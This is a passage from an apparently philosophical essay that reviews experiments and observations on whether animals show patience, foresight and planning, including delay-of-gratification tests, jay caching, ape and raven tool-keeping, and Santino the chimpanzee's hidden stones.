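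People can sometimes commit themselves without prior training. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes a student who goes to the library to write a paper because she would be tempted to see friends or watch television elsewhere. She could do this the first time she had a paper to write, because she can predict the temptation. Rachlin and Green's pigeons had many trials in which to learn where each key led. If a pigeon bound itself in advance against a new temptation without such training, that would be much better evidence that it anticipated its own later desires.

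### Apes, people and cuttlefish that wait

Chimpanzees and bonobos are much more patient than pigeons. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007) gave five chimpanzees and five bonobos a choice between two grape halves now and six later. The bonobos waited 74 seconds on average, and the chimpanzees waited 123 seconds.

The researchers then compared 19 chimpanzees with 40 people from Harvard and a research institute in Leipzig. Each subject could have two pieces of food now or six after two minutes, and the people could pick a food they liked, such as raisins or M&M's. The chimpanzees chose to wait 72 percent of the time in their first session, and the people 19 percent of the time. When neither option involved a wait, both species usually took the six pieces, so the people generally preferred the larger amount.

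The people probably waited less often than the chimpanzees because four more raisins were not worth two minutes of their time, not because they were less prudent. When Rosati and colleagues offered a new group 20 cents now or 60 cents after two minutes, these people waited on 57 percent of trials. The people in both groups also answered questions about larger, imaginary sums. Their average discount rate (k) was 0.0116 per day, which implies that they would wait up to 172 days for $60 instead of taking $20 at once. People can have a conception of their long-term good and still decline to wait two minutes for a snack, so an animal's impatience over food is weak evidence that it lacks such a conception.

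The chimpanzees' patience is also weak evidence that they have a conception of their long-term good. After enough trials, the option with six grape halves could acquire a higher cached value than the option with two, even with the delay counted against it, and the ape would then want it more. Waiting two minutes shows that chimpanzees don't always choose the food within easy reach, but it doesn't show why they chose the delayed food.

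Suter and colleagues question whether waiting longer is the better choice. Suppose an animal can have a small reward at once, which takes 8 seconds to eat, or wait D seconds for one three times as large, which takes 18 seconds to eat. The two give the same amount of food per second when 3 / (D + 18) = 1/8, which happens at a delay of 6 seconds. If the delay is longer, the animal gets less food per second by waiting than by taking the small reward. Like their model, this calculation leaves out the gap between trials.

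Their full model also includes the energy an animal spends while it waits and eats. It predicts that larger animals should wait longer because they burn more energy, even if they are no cleverer. The argument about feeding time is sound, but their figures for apes are doubtful. They put the best wait for a bonobo at 49 seconds by assuming that eating burns three times as much energy as waiting. If it burned twice as much, the same formula would give about 17 seconds. The assumption also implies that a chimpanzee would use roughly 1,740 joules to eat a small reward containing 1,300 joules. The model is therefore a good reason not to rank species by their patience, but we can't use it to work out how long an ape ought to wait.

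Animals only distantly related to apes can also wait for a better reward. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues tested six cuttlefish in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021). Each animal faced two transparent chambers. One held a piece of prawn that it could take immediately, and the other held a live shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer, behind a door that opened later. If it took the prawn, it lost the shrimp. The cuttlefish tolerated delays of 50 to 130 seconds. When the experimenters made the shrimp impossible to get, the animals took the prawn without waiting, so their waiting was not just slowness to attack.

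The cuttlefish that waited longer also learned faster in a separate task, in which the experimenters switched which of two signs led to food. According to the University of Cambridge's *Just like humans, more intelligent jays have greater self-control*, Eurasian jays that waited longer for a favorite food also scored higher on intelligence tests. Six cuttlefish are too few to establish a correlation with much confidence. A reliable correlation would suggest that waiting draws on abilities useful for learning, but those need not include the ability to think about one's life over time. Each cuttlefish wanted a particular shrimp it could see in front of it, a purpose as local and concrete as Korsgaard would expect.

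### Pauses that monkeys may not count

Most of these experiments repeat the same choice many times. If each trial starts right after the previous reward, an animal might choose the smaller, sooner reward just to get through more trials. Experimenters often prevent this by adding a pause after the smaller reward so that every trial lasts equally long. The larger reward then brings more food per hour, and they interpret choosing the smaller one as impatience.

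Tommy Blanchard, John Pearson and Benjamin Hayden argued in *Postreward Delays and Systematic Biases in Measures of Animal Temporal Discounting* (2013) that this interpretation is wrong if monkeys misjudge the pause after the juice. Suppose each trial lasts 6 seconds, and a monkey can have 2 drops of juice after 1 second or 4 drops after 5 seconds. The true rates are 0.33 and 0.67 drops per second. A monkey that counted only a tenth of the pause would treat the trials as lasting 1.5 and 5.1 seconds. It would estimate the rates as 1.33 and 0.78 and choose the smaller reward, even while trying to get as much juice as it could.

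*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes another version of the experiment, in which the same pause followed both rewards. The researchers varied this pause from 0 to 10 seconds. The monkeys' choices depended on its length, but as if it were shorter than it was. They also chose the larger reward more often when the researchers made the end of the pause more noticeable.

*Rationalizing Decision-Making* accepts that the pause matters but doubts that misjudged time is the whole explanation, because animals judge intervals of seconds to minutes quite accurately in other tasks. The monkeys may perceive the pause but not connect it with their earlier choice. Animals do sometimes take such pauses into account. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, eight rats could keep taking rewards from one place or travel to another. They left sooner when the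 pause after each reward lasted 12 seconds than when it lasted 3.

The measured patience of monkeys also changes with the task. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015), four rhesus monkeys made the standard choice on some trials and decided on others when to leave a computerized patch of food. They were much more patient in the patch. The value of k from their standard choices was a poor predictor of their behavior in the patch, and a monkey that was patient in one task on a given day was no more likely to be patient in the other. So k doesn't seem to measure a general concern for the future.

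*Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* reports that monkeys preferred increasing sequences of rewards to decreasing ones. This does not fit a discounting curve, which favors having the best reward first. Velleman's readers would probably recognize the preference, since most people would rather have a life that improves. But the monkeys were choosing between short runs of rewards, so the result does not show that they cared whether their lives improved. They may have preferred the increasing sequences because they remembered the last reward best.

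### How a short-sighted rule can serve an animal well

Wild animals often have to decide when to leave a patch of food, but they probably rarely face a choice between two rewards where taking one means losing the other for good. David Stephens and Dack Anderson argued in 2001 that natural selection could therefore have favored a short-sighted rule, because the rule gives the same answer as careful calculation when an animal is deciding whether to leave a patch.

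Suppose a blue jay spends T seconds traveling to a patch and finding A₁ pellets there. It can then leave for the next patch, or stay for another t seconds and get A₂ more. A jay that always leaves gets A₁ pellets every T seconds, and a jay that always stays gets A₁ + A₂ pellets every T + t seconds. Staying gives more food in the long run when

(A₁ + A₂) / (T + t) > A₁ / T.

Multiplying both sides by T(T + t) gives

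TA₁ + TA₂ > TA₁ + tA₁.

The term TA₁ cancels, and dividing what remains by tT gives

A₂ / t > A₁ / T.

The left side is the rate at which the jay would get its next food if it stayed, and the right side is the rate if it left. A jay that considers only its next food will therefore make the choice that brings the most food over the whole day.

The same jay can do badly in the laboratory, where it waits through an interval I and then chooses between a small amount of food S after a short delay d and a large amount L after a longer delay D. The long-run rates of intake are S / (I + d) and L / (I + D). A jay that counts only the time between choosing and eating compares S / d with L / D. Omitting I exaggerates the advantage of the shorter delay.

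In an example with delays and amounts that Stephens and Anderson used, the interval is 90 seconds and the jay can have 2 pellets after 5 seconds or 4 pellets after 60. A jay following the short-sighted rule compares 2/5 with 4/60, or 0.4 with 0.07 pellets per second, and takes the 2. It gets 2 pellets every 95 seconds, about 76 an hour, when it could have had 4 every 150 seconds, or 96 an hour. In the equivalent patch, it gets its first 2 pellets after 95 seconds and can stay 55 seconds for 2 more. It now compares 2/55 with 2/95, or 0.036 with 0.021, and correctly stays. The 90 seconds are included this time because they come between leaving and the next food.

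Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, report that the jays behaved much as this argument predicts. In the patch version, they mostly chose the option that gave more food in the long run. In the laboratory version, the long-run rate only weakly affected their choices, and they took the smaller reward more often under almost all conditions.

The algebra is correct, but jays may not use this rule. Stephens and Colleen McLinn tested whether jays use one rule in both situations, and their results in *Choice and context* (2003) did not support that idea. In one version, jays in a patch chose between a small amount soon and a larger amount later, just as in the laboratory. If they had followed the same rule, they would have made the same choice, but they were much more patient in the patch.

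Pigeons that seem patient in a patch may simply prefer to stay where they have just been fed. Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024), in *Pigeons’ (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, found that six pigeons mostly stayed when staying brought the larger reward, which looked like self-control. They also mostly stayed when staying brought the smaller reward, and even when both rewards involved the same delay.

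So an animal can feed itself very efficiently over a day without thinking about the day. It can also lose food in an experiment because a rule that works well elsewhere fails there, so its losses don't show that it is indifferent to its future. Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, used computer models to show that taking rewards early can be the better strategy when later ones are uncertain. An animal whose food often escapes, or whose companions steal it, might therefore do best over its lifetime by being impatient. But uncertainty probably doesn't explain the experimental results, because according to Stevens and Stephens, birds and people did not become more impatient when experimenters sometimes interrupted the wait.

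### Chickens that choose a painkiller

Welfare scientists also study animals' choices, but for the more practical purpose of finding out what animals want. They let animals choose between floors, companions or feeds, and may measure how hard an animal will work to get what it wants. These preference tests reveal preference interests, but they reveal welfare interests only as far as the animal wants what is good for it.

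Broilers, chickens raised for meat, often go lame. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, Danbury and colleagues (2000) taught lame and healthy birds to tell apart two feeds of different colors, one containing a painkiller, and then offered them both. The lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than the healthy ones did, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share of drugged feed in its diet.

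Carprofen seems to help lame chickens. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, lame birds took about 34 seconds to get through an obstacle course without the drug and 18 seconds with it, while healthy birds took about 11 seconds either way. It is less certain that lame birds seek the drug. Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens’ performance*, note that a later study failed to replicate the feeding result. In their own tests, carprofen made lame birds stand longer in shallow water but did not make them cross an obstacle more often.

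If Danbury's result is right, lameness probably hurts the birds, and relief is good for them from their own point of view. But this does not show that they act for the sake of their interests. As with the lambs that chose a remedy for their illness, a bird in pain could come to like the food that had made it feel better without having any opinion about its health.

Broiler chickens go lame partly because they grow so fast, so eating less would be better for their legs. But they eat a great deal when allowed to, and farmers restrict the food of broilers kept for breeding because birds that eat freely become obese and tend to die early. A lame broiler might therefore choose the painkiller, which is good for it, but keep harming itself by overeating. Both choices make sense if the bird acts on its present pain and hunger.

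Rats can harm themselves even faster. *Toxicity Associated With Long-term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-administration in the Rat* (Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise, 1985) reports that when rats could give themselves unlimited drugs, 90 percent of those with cocaine and 36 percent of those with heroin died within 30 days. This is good evidence that an animal's strongest preference can conflict with its welfare, but poor evidence about prudence. People who know what a drug is doing to them often keep taking it, and the rats had no way to know, just as a chicken has no way to know that today's food will hurt its legs in three weeks.

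## Planning experiments with animals

Unlike the overeating chickens, the animals in planning experiments can learn what is going to happen. The experimenters then observe what the animals do when given a chance to prepare. These experiments are the most direct experimental test of Korsgaard's claim that animals appear to have no grip on the future.

### Needs that an animal does not feel yet

In 1985, the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler proposed that only humans can act to meet a need they do not currently have. A hungry ape may go to great trouble to get food, but on this view an ape that isn't thirsty will not save water for later. Psychologists call this the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015) describes its refutation as the gold standard in research on animal planning.

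The urge to hide things can develop without any thought of eating them later, so a squirrel burying nuts does not necessarily refute the hypothesis. Young jays, for example, hide all sorts of objects before they have begun to retrieve any. McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2005 that rats kept storing food in places where it was repeatedly stolen or spoiled, even though they avoided those places when collecting food. Defenders of the hypothesis therefore apply it only to behavior that is not instinctive.

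The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a different test in 2005. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (2014) retells the Estonian children's story on which he based it. A girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she cannot have any because she did not bring a spoon. The next night she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand. To pass Tulving's *spoon test*, an animal must remember what it lacked on an earlier occasion and take an object it cannot use now so that it can use it later, somewhere else. Tulving thought that only humans could do this, and he accepted that he would be wrong if even one other species passed.

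The spoon test shows that the girl foresees an event, but it leaves open the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis that non-human animals cannot foresee needs they do not currently feel. She wants pudding when she takes the spoon to bed as much as she will at the party.

Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, who coined the phrase "mental time travel" for reliving the past and imagining the future, ask experimenters to use several controls.

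| Control | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| A single test trial | The animal learned during the test which choice pays |
| A new problem | Earlier training or instinct supplied the answer |
| Choosing at a different time and place from using | The sight of the apparatus prompted the choice |
| Problems of several kinds, such as food, thirst and cold | The animal has one specialized habit, such as storing food |
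| A present need that differs from the future one | The animal acted on what it wants now |

Children can meet most of these conditions. In an experiment Suddendorf and colleagues reported in 2011, children found that a key of a certain shape opened a box of stickers, and then saw that the key was broken. After 15 minutes of games in another room, they could take one of four keys back with them. Of the four-year-olds, 65 percent chose the right key, compared with 29 percent of the three-year-olds, which is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

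*A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* calls the demand for a single trial unrealistic for apes, because nobody can tell an ape that it will be going back to the first room. This is fair, since an ape may need many experiences to learn what is going to happen. But it does not need repeated rewards for preparing, and those rewards make the results of a test hard to interpret.

### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

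Caroline Raby and colleagues separated these two kinds of experience in a 2007 study of western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it. On six successive days, each jay spent the early morning in one of two rooms. One room always had breakfast, and the other had no food for the first two hours. The food was powdered so that the birds could not store it. On the sixth evening, the experimenters gave the jays whole food for the first time and let them into both rooms. *Time in mind*, a review from January 2026, reports that the eight birds stored about 16.3 items on average in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, and that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

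In a second experiment, each room had a different food at breakfast. The jays preferred to store in each room the food they had not found there before.

Nobody had ever rewarded these jays for storing food in either room, so a cached value for doing so cannot explain their choice. But jays given nuts want to store them anyway, and the experiment tested only where they put them. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays might tend to spread each kind of food around, which would protect them from a thief that raids one place. A jay with this tendency needs to know that a room has had no peanuts in it, but it need not expect to be hungry there tomorrow.

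*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which planning and spreading food evenly would lead to opposite choices. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation, one each morning for nine mornings, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A jay might find peanuts in compartment A on day 1, macadamias on day 4 and peanuts again on day 7. If the pattern continued, it would find macadamias in A on day 10. A jay planning for day 10 should therefore store peanuts in A. A jay that spread its food evenly should store more peanuts in compartment B than in A or C, because peanuts had appeared once in B and twice in each of the others.

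The six jays did neither. In the best-fitting model, which had a probability of 0.997 among those compared, each bird had its own favorite food and ignored the compartment. In a simpler version of the experiment, the compartments either had food or had none. An even spread of nuts across the compartments again fitted best, with a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for Shettleworth's idea and 0.002 for planning. One jay put 7, 8 and 7 nuts in the three compartments.

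This is only weak evidence that jays cannot plan. Each bird had one test per experiment, and in the first experiment one bird stored nothing and another stored a single nut. The task was also much harder than Raby's. A jay had to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day cycle after seeing each compartment three times for fifteen minutes, and many people would need to write the cycles down to do that.

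Other jays have also failed to repeat the scrub-jays' success. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, Canada jays did not preferentially store food where they had learned to expect no breakfast. Amodio and colleagues called for Raby's experiment with scrub-jays to be repeated. Reviews from the last year, including *Time in mind* and *Episodic memory in animals?* (November 2025), still cite the original experiment on eight birds. A jay that fails such a test has as strong an interest in breakfast as one that passes, but it may be unable to act on that interest the night before.

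### Wanting later what one does not want now

An animal that has eaten a lot of one food wants less of it for a while but still wants other foods. In 2007, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton used this effect to test whether scrub-jays store food according to their present appetite or their later one. For example, a jay might eat its fill of pine nuts and then have the chance to store pine nuts or kibble. Before it returns to its stores, the experimenters feed it its fill of kibble, so it will then prefer pine nuts. A jay that follows its present appetite should store kibble, and one that anticipates its later appetite should store pine nuts. The first time they stored food, the jays favored the food they still wanted. From the second time on, the jays whose appetite would change favored the food they were full of.

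The birds stored a food they did not currently want to eat, which counts against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis as originally stated. But they did so only after they had returned to their stores once. Amodio and colleagues describe how learning could explain this. When a jay finds pine nuts when it badly wants them, it may remember having put them there, and storing pine nuts then becomes more attractive. The jay connects the reward to an earlier act it remembers, much as Garcia's rats connected illness to an earlier taste. This explanation requires the jay to remember a good deal but not to look ahead.

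Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, report that Eurasian jays could provide for two different future desires despite a conflicting present desire. They argue that their results answer the criticisms of the earlier study. Of all the jay experiments, this one comes closest to testing several needs at once. But the jays had several sessions in which to learn from what they found in their stores, and they did not have to provide less for one future desire in order to provide for the other.

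Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts tested the hypothesis with thirst in 2006. Two squirrel monkeys could choose between one date and four. Dates make a monkey thirsty, and the experimenters had taken away the water. They returned it after half an hour if the monkey took one date, but only after three hours if it took four. The monkeys normally preferred four dates, but over repeated trials they began to choose one. Rats in a similar experiment kept choosing the larger amount. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that rhesus monkeys later failed too.

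The squirrel monkeys changed their preference gradually, which suggests that they learned it. Each time a monkey took four dates, it went without water for the afternoon, so four dates may have become less appealing. Expected thirst would be a much better explanation if a monkey had chosen one date as soon as it understood when the water would return. The experiment tested only two monkeys and did not succeed with the other species, so it adds little to the case for foresight.

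### Apes, ravens and crows that keep tools

The ape experiments follow Tulving's story more closely. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to get grapes out of an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus and put out two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. After five minutes, each ape had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later it could go back to the apparatus, which was now open.

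On average, the apes took a suitable tool with them and brought it back on 7 of 16 trials. The best orangutan succeeded 15 times and the worst performers only twice. An ape choosing at random would take a suitable tool a quarter of the time. If we also assume a 50% chance that it remembers to bring the tool back, as *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* does, the ape would succeed about twice in 16 trials. Two of the apes also did better than chance when they had to wait 14 hours.

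To check that the apes did not just like the tools, Mulcahy and Call gave four new apes a grape for bringing the tool back, without letting them use it. These apes did badly, and the experimenters concluded that the others had been planning. But two of the four never brought the tool back, so they never learned that doing so earned a grape. The other two succeeded twice each in 16 trials, the same as the weakest apes in the main experiment. So the comparison cannot show whether the apes in the main experiment were planning or had just learned that bringing the tool back led to a reward.

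Mathias Osvath and Helena Osvath tested two chimpanzees and an orangutan in 2008. The apes learned to suck fruit soup out of a container through a hose. Later, in a room from which they could not see the container, they chose one of four objects, including the hose, about an hour before they could go to the soup. Each ape chose the hose on 11 or 12 of 14 trials. They did about as well when one of the other objects was a grape, which they could have eaten immediately.

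In a further test in this study, apes that had already taken a hose and could choose again tended to take the grape, so they did not simply prefer hoses to grapes. In another, the apes picked a usable tool from among objects they had never seen. *Why might animals remember?* cites the study as evidence that apes can acquire tools for problems they anticipate. A skeptic can answer that a second hose had never brought extra soup, and that the new tools resembled a hose. Both answers are reasonable, but each assumes the apes knew more about what the hose was for.

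Other apes have done much worse. When Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck gave ten chimpanzees a chance to keep a hook for getting juice, only three succeeded on any of 17 trials. Their chimpanzees also failed to keep tokens to exchange with a person for food. Osvath and Persson's *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) reports that apes succeeded at such an exchange under somewhat different conditions. This suggests that the procedure contributed to the failures as much as the chimpanzees' abilities did.

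Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, extended these tests to ravens, which do not use tools in the wild. Five ravens learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. They later had to choose the stone or the cap from among useless objects, 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. In some tests they could take a small treat immediately instead. The ravens usually chose the useful object, and by the last tests they almost always did.

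Kabadayi and Osvath argued that an instinct for storing food could not explain the result, because ravens do not normally use stones or barter. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf replied that a simpler explanation might. The stone and the cap had often led to food and the other objects never had, so a raven could choose correctly by taking whatever had brought food before, without thinking about the future. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, also concluded that the experiment does not demonstrate planning.

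### How a stone becomes worth taking

In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) tested the critics' explanation by simulating Mulcahy and Call's apes and Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens. His simulated animals learn cached values by a rule much like the one for the dog and the bait. They store one number for how good it is to do something with an object, and another for how good it is to meet a given object or situation. Because of the second number, seeing the box becomes rewarding once it has led to food often enough, and then whatever led to the box becomes rewarding too.

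A simplified version with Lind's settings shows how this happens. The learning rate is 0.2 and the food is worth 6. Taking any object starts with a value of 1, and the sight of the box starts with a value of 0. On each training trial, the raven takes the stone, comes to the box, drops the stone in and eats.

| Training trial | Value of taking the stone, after the trial | Value of seeing the box, after the trial |
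|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 3.54 |
| 8 | 3.15 | 4.99 |

Taking the stone loses value on the first trial, because the box has no value yet. After that, the box's value raises the value of taking the stone. The ravens had at least eight such trials. They also had time to handle the useless objects without getting any food. Lind counted this as five unrewarded tries, which reduce the value of taking a useless object from 1 to 0.33.

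The simulated raven then chooses with a probability that depends on these values:

probability of taking the stone = e^(value of stone) / sum of e^(value) over all the objects.

With one stone and three useless objects, this gives a probability of choosing the stone of 23.3 / (23.3 + 3 × 1.39), or about 85 percent, before any test trials. Without the earlier experience of the useless objects, it would be 74 percent. If the box could not pass on its value, taking the stone would never seem to lead to anything good, and the raven would choose it only 22 percent of the time.

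The same numbers produce what looks like self-control, because a stone worth 3.15 is more attractive than a small treat worth 2. After the 35 training trials the ravens had, the bottle cap would be worth nearly 6, and the simulated bird would prefer it to the treat by more than 50 to 1. The length of the wait makes almost no difference because these values are long-term memories. Lind points out that a raven trained to hand over caps still remembers the next day that caps are good.

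Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study with the same settings. They chose the useful object well above chance, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, which had less training and no practice with the useless objects. The simulation also reproduced the dip in the real ravens' performance when the treat first appeared, and their near-perfect choices once the wait was removed. The simulated ravens did less well with the stone than the real ones, and the fit was worst for the four apes that got a grape without using the tool.

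The simulation shows that animals without foresight would probably have made choices similar to those of the apes and ravens, which brings the likelihood ratio close to 1. It does not prove that the apes and ravens lacked foresight. Osvath and Kabadayi had defended their interpretation in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018), which defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what one can currently sense, in areas where one has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind answers that his simulated animals meet this definition, although they cannot picture a future. If so, the definition is too weak to separate specific foresight from local desire.

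*A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* gave three reasons for doubting that learning explains the apes' success. If the apes were only learning, the tool should lose value over the test trials, since they could not use it at once. They should also perform much alike, but some did very well and others very badly. And monkeys learn such associations well, yet long-tailed macaques failed all 17 of their trials. Lind's model answers the first objection, because the tool keeps its value as long as it eventually leads to food. The variation among apes does not rule out learning either, since animals differ in how much they explore and how readily they carry things. The macaques' failure is harder to explain; Lind suggests that species may differ in what they are inclined to do with objects, but his simulation does not test this.

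Lind's model also leaves out several of the best results. Lind says the food-storing experiments are beyond the model, which doesn't include changing appetites such as hunger and fullness. He didn't simulate the experiments in which apes chose unfamiliar tools, or chose the grape once they had a hose.

A later experiment with New Caledonian crows avoids the weakness that his simulation exposed. In 2020, Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed each crow one of two devices with food inside. Five minutes later the crow could choose among five objects, and ten minutes after that it could reach the device. The crows chose the tool that fitted the device they had seen, rather than a tool that had been useful before or a small piece of food. A bird that always took the object with the highest fixed value could not have done this, because the right tool changed with the device.

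The crows may still have succeeded without foresight. Seeing a device could remind a crow of the tool that goes with it, as a command prompts a trick, and the crow would then only have to remember the device for five minutes. De Mahy and colleagues disputed that the crows had planned, and Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2021) replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*. Suddendorf, who had criticized the claims about apes and ravens, co-wrote the reply.

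### Animals that may represent only the present

In 2019, the philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack gave a more general explanation of such results. They argued that animals keep a model of how the world is now and update it when they learn something new. If someone moves a dog's bowl from the kitchen to the hall, the dog's model now has the bowl in the hall, but it doesn't represent that the bowl used to be in the kitchen or that it will be back there tomorrow. Adult humans have such a model too, but they can also think about other times.

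An animal with only a model of the present can learn that one event regularly follows another, and an internal timer can change the model without any new observation. A jay that stored worms some days ago may come to treat them as rotten without remembering the day it stored them. On this theory, Raby's jays represented one room as a place without breakfast and stored food there, and the apes represented an apparatus next door with grapes in it and wanted the tool that went with it. Both relied on facts that were already true when they acted.

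Recordings from rats' place cells include activity that represents the path ahead. This may seem to refute the theory, since the cells appear to represent the future. Evidence of this kind helped to change the mind of Corballis, who had argued alongside Suddendorf that only humans have episodic memory, the ability to re-live particular events. Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence* describes him as a recent ally of those who think other animals have it. Hoerl and McCormack can reply that the far end of the maze exists now, so a rat can represent a place it is not in without representing a future time.

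This reply is much less convincing for outcomes that do not exist yet. When a dog leaves the bait alone because it has worked out that punishment would follow, there is no present punishment for it to represent. Hoerl and McCormack could treat the danger as a present feature of the bait, but we can redescribe any expectation this way, for example by calling a dark cloud "rain-bringing". If every success can be redescribed, no experiment could count against the theory.

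The theory is most useful where it makes a risky prediction. An animal that represents only the present should do badly when the present facts stay the same but the right action depends on the order of future events. Two dolphins described in Literary Hub's *Instinct vs. Insight* failed a task much like this. They had to put a weight into an apparatus and then use a stick before a door closed. They kept dropping the weight in first and then racing off to fetch the stick, and they gave up after the door repeatedly shut before they got back. They never fetched the stick first. Amodio and colleagues' jays also failed when the right choice depended on which day came next. Both failures fit the theory, but an animal that could think about the future might also fail if it were poor at changing a practiced routine or keeping track of two cycles.

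If Hoerl and McCormack are right, Korsgaard's premise about the future is true in a strong sense, because an animal that cannot represent any time but the present cannot foresee even one cold night, let alone consider its long-term good. Even if they are wrong, her premise may be true of most animals.

### Several needs at once

The ravens and Mulcahy and Call's apes may have had only local desires for objects that training had made attractive. The choices of the squirrel monkeys, and of the jays that stored food they were already full of, also fit learning well, so they are little evidence of anything more. Raby's jays, the apes with unfamiliar tools and the crows are better candidates for specific foresight, because they could not have learned the right choice simply by being rewarded for it. I think this is moderate evidence that some birds and apes can provide for a particular future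 event, and somewhat weaker evidence that they can provide for a need they do not yet feel. Korsgaard's denial that animals have any grasp of the future therefore looks too confident.

None of these experiments tests whether an animal has an overall conception of its long-term good. A jay can store food for breakfast without comparing breakfast with anything else that will matter to it. To find out whether an animal weighs its future needs against each other, an experimenter would have to make it give up one for the sake of others.

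Suppose some apes learn that a red door leads to a room without water, a blue door to a cold room and a yellow door to a room without food. They have nothing to carry during this training, so nobody rewards them for preparing. They also learn that when they see three doors in a row, they will sleep in the rooms behind them over the next three nights. One warm afternoon, after a good meal and a drink, an ape sees a red, a blue and a yellow door. It can take either a blanket or a bag of food and water.

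The experimenters would test other apes to find out how much each item is worth on the night it is needed. Say the blanket is worth 5, and the water and the food 4 each.

| What the ape expects | Value of the blanket | Value of the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst, then cold, then hunger | 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Thirst, then cold, then a night with food provided | 5 | 4 |

An ape that prepared only for its strongest coming need would take the blanket in both cases. An ape that preferred two things to one would always take the bag. Only an ape that combined its needs would take the bag in the first case and the blanket in the second. Spreading the needs over three nights prevents an ape from finding the answer by imagining a single evening on which it is cold, thirsty and hungry.

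With one trial of each kind, an ape choosing at random would get both right a quarter of the time, and six such apes would all do so about once in 4,096 experiments. Success would show that apes can weigh needs over three nights, which is far short of a lifetime. Failure would be much harder to interpret, since the apes might not have understood what the row of doors meant.

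## Observations of animals that seem to provide for their future

Outside the laboratory, animals prepare for needs that are months away. A squirrel born in spring buries nuts in its first autumn, before it has seen a winter. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised young red squirrels alone, on liquid food and with no soil to dig in. When he gave them nuts, the squirrels tried to bury them in the bare floor.

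These squirrels could not have remembered a hungry winter or copied an older squirrel. They inherited a tendency to bury nuts, presumably because squirrels with stores of food more often lived until spring. Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013), in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, similarly note that animals can time long-distance migration well by following innate rules. So an animal's behavior can benefit it months later even if it never looks ahead.

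Researchers who claim that animals plan usually rely on behavior that benefits the animal within a day. Inheritance is a less obvious explanation for this behavior, but the animal may have learned it from its own earlier success or by watching others.

### Santino's stones

In 1997, Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, threw unusually many stones at visitors for several days, and keepers found five piles of stones on the shore of his island, facing the public. A keeper then hid and saw him take stones out of the moat in the morning and pile them up. He threw them hours later. The next year, he also began to break pieces off the concrete. *Spontaneous planning for future stone throwing by a male chimpanzee* (Osvath, 2009) describes the behavior, which staff had seen many times over a decade.

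Osvath concluded that apes "consider the future in a very complex way", according to Mongabay's *Dedicated rock throwing chimp proves longterm planning* (2009). He stressed that the chimpanzee Santino was calm when he gathered the stones and agitated when he threw them. *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness* quotes Osvath as saying that an animal plans for a future state only if its state of mind while preparing differs from its state of mind later.

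Critics replied that nobody had recorded how the first piles came about. Santino may have taken stones out of the water for some other reason and found them handy when a crowd annoyed him. Gathering stones could then have become attractive in itself, as taking a stone did for Lind's simulated ravens.

Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, answer that learning alone cannot easily explain the long delays and the making of projectiles. They also cite the experiments in which apes kept tools, but Lind's later simulations weakened that support.

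Their own observations from 2010 are more interesting. When the season's first visitors came, Santino displayed aggressively three times, and each time the guide moved the group back before he could throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he strolled toward it, stopped to bite into an apple, and suddenly threw. The next day, after two more failures, he waited until the visitors had left, carried a heap of hay to a spot near where they had stood, and put projectiles under it. When the visitors came back an hour later, he was sitting beside the hay, and he threw a projectile without displaying first.

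Over the season, the researchers recovered 46 projectiles, 35 of them from under hay or behind logs and a rock. Santino displayed before seven of the eight throws or attempted throws with projectiles in plain view, but before none of the eight throws they saw him make with projectiles from hiding places. In 2011, when he had an injured hip, he stored and threw nothing.

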